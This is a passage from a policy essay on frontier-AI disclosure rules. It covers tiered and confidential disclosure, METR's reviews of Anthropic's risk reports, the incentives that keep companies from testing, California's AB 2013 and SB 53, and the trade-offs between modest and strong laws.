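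The redactions withheld a good deal from readers. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would help to have other experts look at it.

### Who sees the rest?

The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which a company publishes a summary and gives the details to regulators or auditors. Charnock and colleagues rely on it heavily. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants also supported it and suggested that different bodies could receive different levels of detail depending on their security clearance or legal role.

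Tiered disclosure can work on some subjects. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. In METR's spring study of the risk from misaligned agents, the four companies made no redactions that were important to the conclusions, except those METR noted in the report. But Anthropic became much more protective of information about the speed of its research.

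A summary can also leave readers more confident than they should be. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

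METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement because METR had read the private version of the report and was free to comment. Tiered disclosure is much more useful to the public when the people who see the details can disagree publicly.

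It also matters who chooses those people. In late November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that Anthropic could keep the material from the public, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

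Trade secrets may not be safe with a parliamentary committee. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the risk of leaks as one reason companies are reluctant to report even to governments. But if a company decides for itself who may see the details, it gets only as much oversight as it wants. Tiered disclosure fully answers the argument from harm only if a law specifies who is entitled to the details. SB 53 goes some way towards this with its confidential summaries of internal-use risk.

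### Looking less hard for problems

A duty to publish test results can give a company a reason not to run tests, because nobody can make it publish results it doesn't have.

Suppose a stress test costs a developer $1 million. If published, a good result (80% likely) would be worth $5 million in extra trust, and a bad one (20% likely) would cost $30 million in lost contracts and bad publicity. If the developer may keep quiet about a bad result, it can expect to gain $3 million, so it runs the test. If it has to publish whatever it finds, it can expect to lose $3 million, so it doesn't run the test, and neither the public nor the developer learns of any flaw the test would have found.

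Keeping quiet helps the developer only if outsiders don't know that it ran the test. If they did, they would assume the worst.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, made a general version of this argument. If companies' knowledge is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use the information. But companies learn more about their products' risks when they're allowed to stay silent, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off. The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Customers who expect full compensation have less reason to care about a bad test result, so the company loses nothing by publishing it.

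In an earlier model, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) was less sympathetic to sellers. He found that people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. Both papers are theoretical, but the later one seems closer to AI safety, because few people worry that developers put too much effort into looking for dangers.

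Companies have a reason to avoid finding problems even without a duty to publish, since their internal documents can come out in a lawsuit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a lawyers' guide to writing corporate documents that minimise litigation risk. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the Ford Pinto case, as a precedent for companies losing in court after staff discussed risks in writing. It argues that the remedy is to require documentation and let outsiders examine it. In the example, a law requiring the stress test would stop the developer from saving money by skipping it. But the developer could still run an easy version, and the law would not cover tests that no regulator has thought of.

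Confidential review helps more with those. If the developer in the example had to report a bad result only to a regulator, it would still run the test as long as the regulator's response cost it less than $15 million. That won't always be true. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that a company could face criminal penalties for some results, such as a finding that its model can work out nuclear secrets. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested safe harbours to encourage reporting. These would have the drawbacks of other liability shields unless they covered only the report itself.

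There is a little evidence on how a company reacts to unwelcome findings. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and insufficiently detailed questions. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access again that summer, and employee-like access in October. So public criticism didn't deter Anthropic from outside scrutiny, although a company that volunteers for review is probably less sensitive to criticism than one that avoids it.

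### Long documents that nobody can use

Another reason to stop at the minimum is that further disclosure may do no good. Shen and colleagues describe three mistakes behind rules on AI training data. Drafters ask for information that doesn't serve the rule's purpose, so a novelist, for example, still can't find out whether a model was trained on her book. They assume companies will comply and tell the truth. They also assume that accurate information will change what somebody does.

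Advocates of AI transparency often cite nutrition labels as a model, but officials have struggled to check them. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies responsible for food labels later gave up random sampling. After companies had to declare sesame, they also reported it as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise list every conceivable risk, making it hard for readers to find the one that worried its staff.

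California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the best AI example so far. Legislators first wanted "a description" of the data and then settled for "a high-level summary". They also let companies give the number of data points as a general range. By January 2026, when the law took effect, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published something:

- OpenAI posted a short document naming broad kinds of source, such as public data, data from partners and data from users.
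- Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, which acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted and personal material.
- Anthropic posted the most detailed document and tried to address every item in the law.

Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech and destroys trade secrets. xAI also complained that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit, and Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism.

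The companies had little reason to be more specific. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely penalty, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is at most $2,500 per violation. A detailed answer, however, could help an author sue for copyright infringement. If being specific raised a company's expected legal costs by $1 million, a vague answer would cost as much only if it led to 400 violations at the maximum penalty.

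AB 2013's long, open-ended list therefore produced little information. This is a better argument for asking a few precise questions and having somebody check the answers than for modest lists, because the amendments that made the law more modest also made the answers vaguer. The common worry that disclosures overwhelm ordinary readers is also weaker for frontier AI. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for everyone else, and these people already read most system cards. Researchers like SaferAI's, who scored a framework on 65 criteria, could handle fifteen answers about internal deployment.

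### Lists with an end

A closed list, which contains everything a company has to disclose, has two advantages. The company knows when it has finished, and readers can compare its answers with a competitor's. Investors found such comparisons hard to make under the SEC's open-ended workforce rule.

Perault's *AI Model Facts* proposes a short list of required disclosures. Developers of base models would publish the date their training data ends, the release date, the supported languages, the location of their headquarters, a link to their terms of service, and perhaps scores on well-established benchmarks. Anything else would be voluntary. Perault wrote this for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and presents itself as their advocate, so one would expect the proposal to favour light rules.

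The argument about cost is still sound. If a disclosure that satisfies lawyers costs $2 million to produce, it would take up 0.4% of a company's revenue at $500 million and 20% at $10 million. But a drafter can address this by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from most of its duties. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of answering their fifteen questions, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, and later reports to be fairly cheap for a company that already writes system cards.

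Perault's constitutional argument is harder to answer. American courts are most willing to uphold compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court ruled against California laws that made companies assess risks to children or explain their content policies, partly because these laws required them to express opinions. A company would have a better chance of getting a court to strike down a duty to disclose anything else an outside expert needs to judge the risk than a duty to report what share of changes an expert reviews, because the first requires a judgement and the second only a fact. A state that wants such a residual duty should expect to defend it in court. A closed list isn't entirely safe either, as Perault thinks many proposed safety disclosures would also fail.

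A reader could not learn from the six facts whether a developer has tested its safeguards. Perault expects companies to compete by volunteering more information, and mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as something others might imitate. That could happen, but only if outsiders keep rewarding the extra disclosure.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) made a different case for a light standard. It argued mainly that AI testing methods go out of date within months, so a rigid list of tests could force companies to keep running obsolete ones. It proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and system cards, with redactions for sensitive information, and that lying about compliance be illegal. It suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending.

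This proposal would have required very little change from Anthropic, which was already publishing both documents and said the framework it had in mind was similar to its own policy. It would also have prevented rivals from withdrawing theirs. Still, the worry about obsolete tests is reasonable, and the RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro scores in the fifteen questions may soon be an example. But the flexibility Anthropic argued for makes it harder for readers to compare companies, and easier comparison is one of the best reasons for having a closed list.

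Anthropic also called its proposal an interim step, and its position has since changed. White's letter mentions an essay that Dario Amodei published in the first week of December 2026, which gives five principles for AI safety legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

### Half a loaf

A modest list of required disclosures may be the only one that can become law, as SB 53 did after Governor Newsom had vetoed the more demanding SB 1047. A weak law can still raise standards at the weakest companies, as the staffing rules did among nonprofit nursing homes. In some economic models, a minimum raises standards at every company.

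*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that Newsom commissioned between the two bills, contains support for both sides. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found that the industry hadn't settled on transparency norms, and they wanted policies that generate evidence for later rules. This favours starting early, even with a small requirement. But they also warned that early choices can shape policy for a long time, and a legislature that has just passed a law may not want to reopen it.

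If a modest law delays a stronger one, whether it is worth having depends on how long the delay is. Suppose a law that gets four answers a year from each developer takes effect in 2026. Without it, a law requiring ten answers a year would have taken effect in 2028, and each developer would have given 30 answers by the end of 2030. If the modest law delays the stronger one by a year, each developer gives 32 answers by then, so passing the modest law is slightly better. If the delay is two years, the total is only 26. If models become more dangerous each year, later answers matter more, so even a one-year delay could be too long.

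If a stronger bill fails after a weaker one passes, that doesn't prove the weaker law blocked it, because the stronger bill might have failed anyway. SB 1047, for example, failed before SB 53 existed. It would be better evidence if legislators who had supported a stronger bill dropped it because they thought the existing law had dealt with the problem, or if lobbyists' records showed that companies used the weaker law to make this argument. Researchers could also compare states after the same alarming incident. If states with a modest law responded more slowly than similar states with no law, the modest law probably slowed the response.

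Illinois shows how difficult that comparison would be. It may have been able to go further than California and New York because it had no weaker law of its own. But its legislators borrowed much of their text from the other two states, so without those modest laws Illinois might have taken longer to pass anything.
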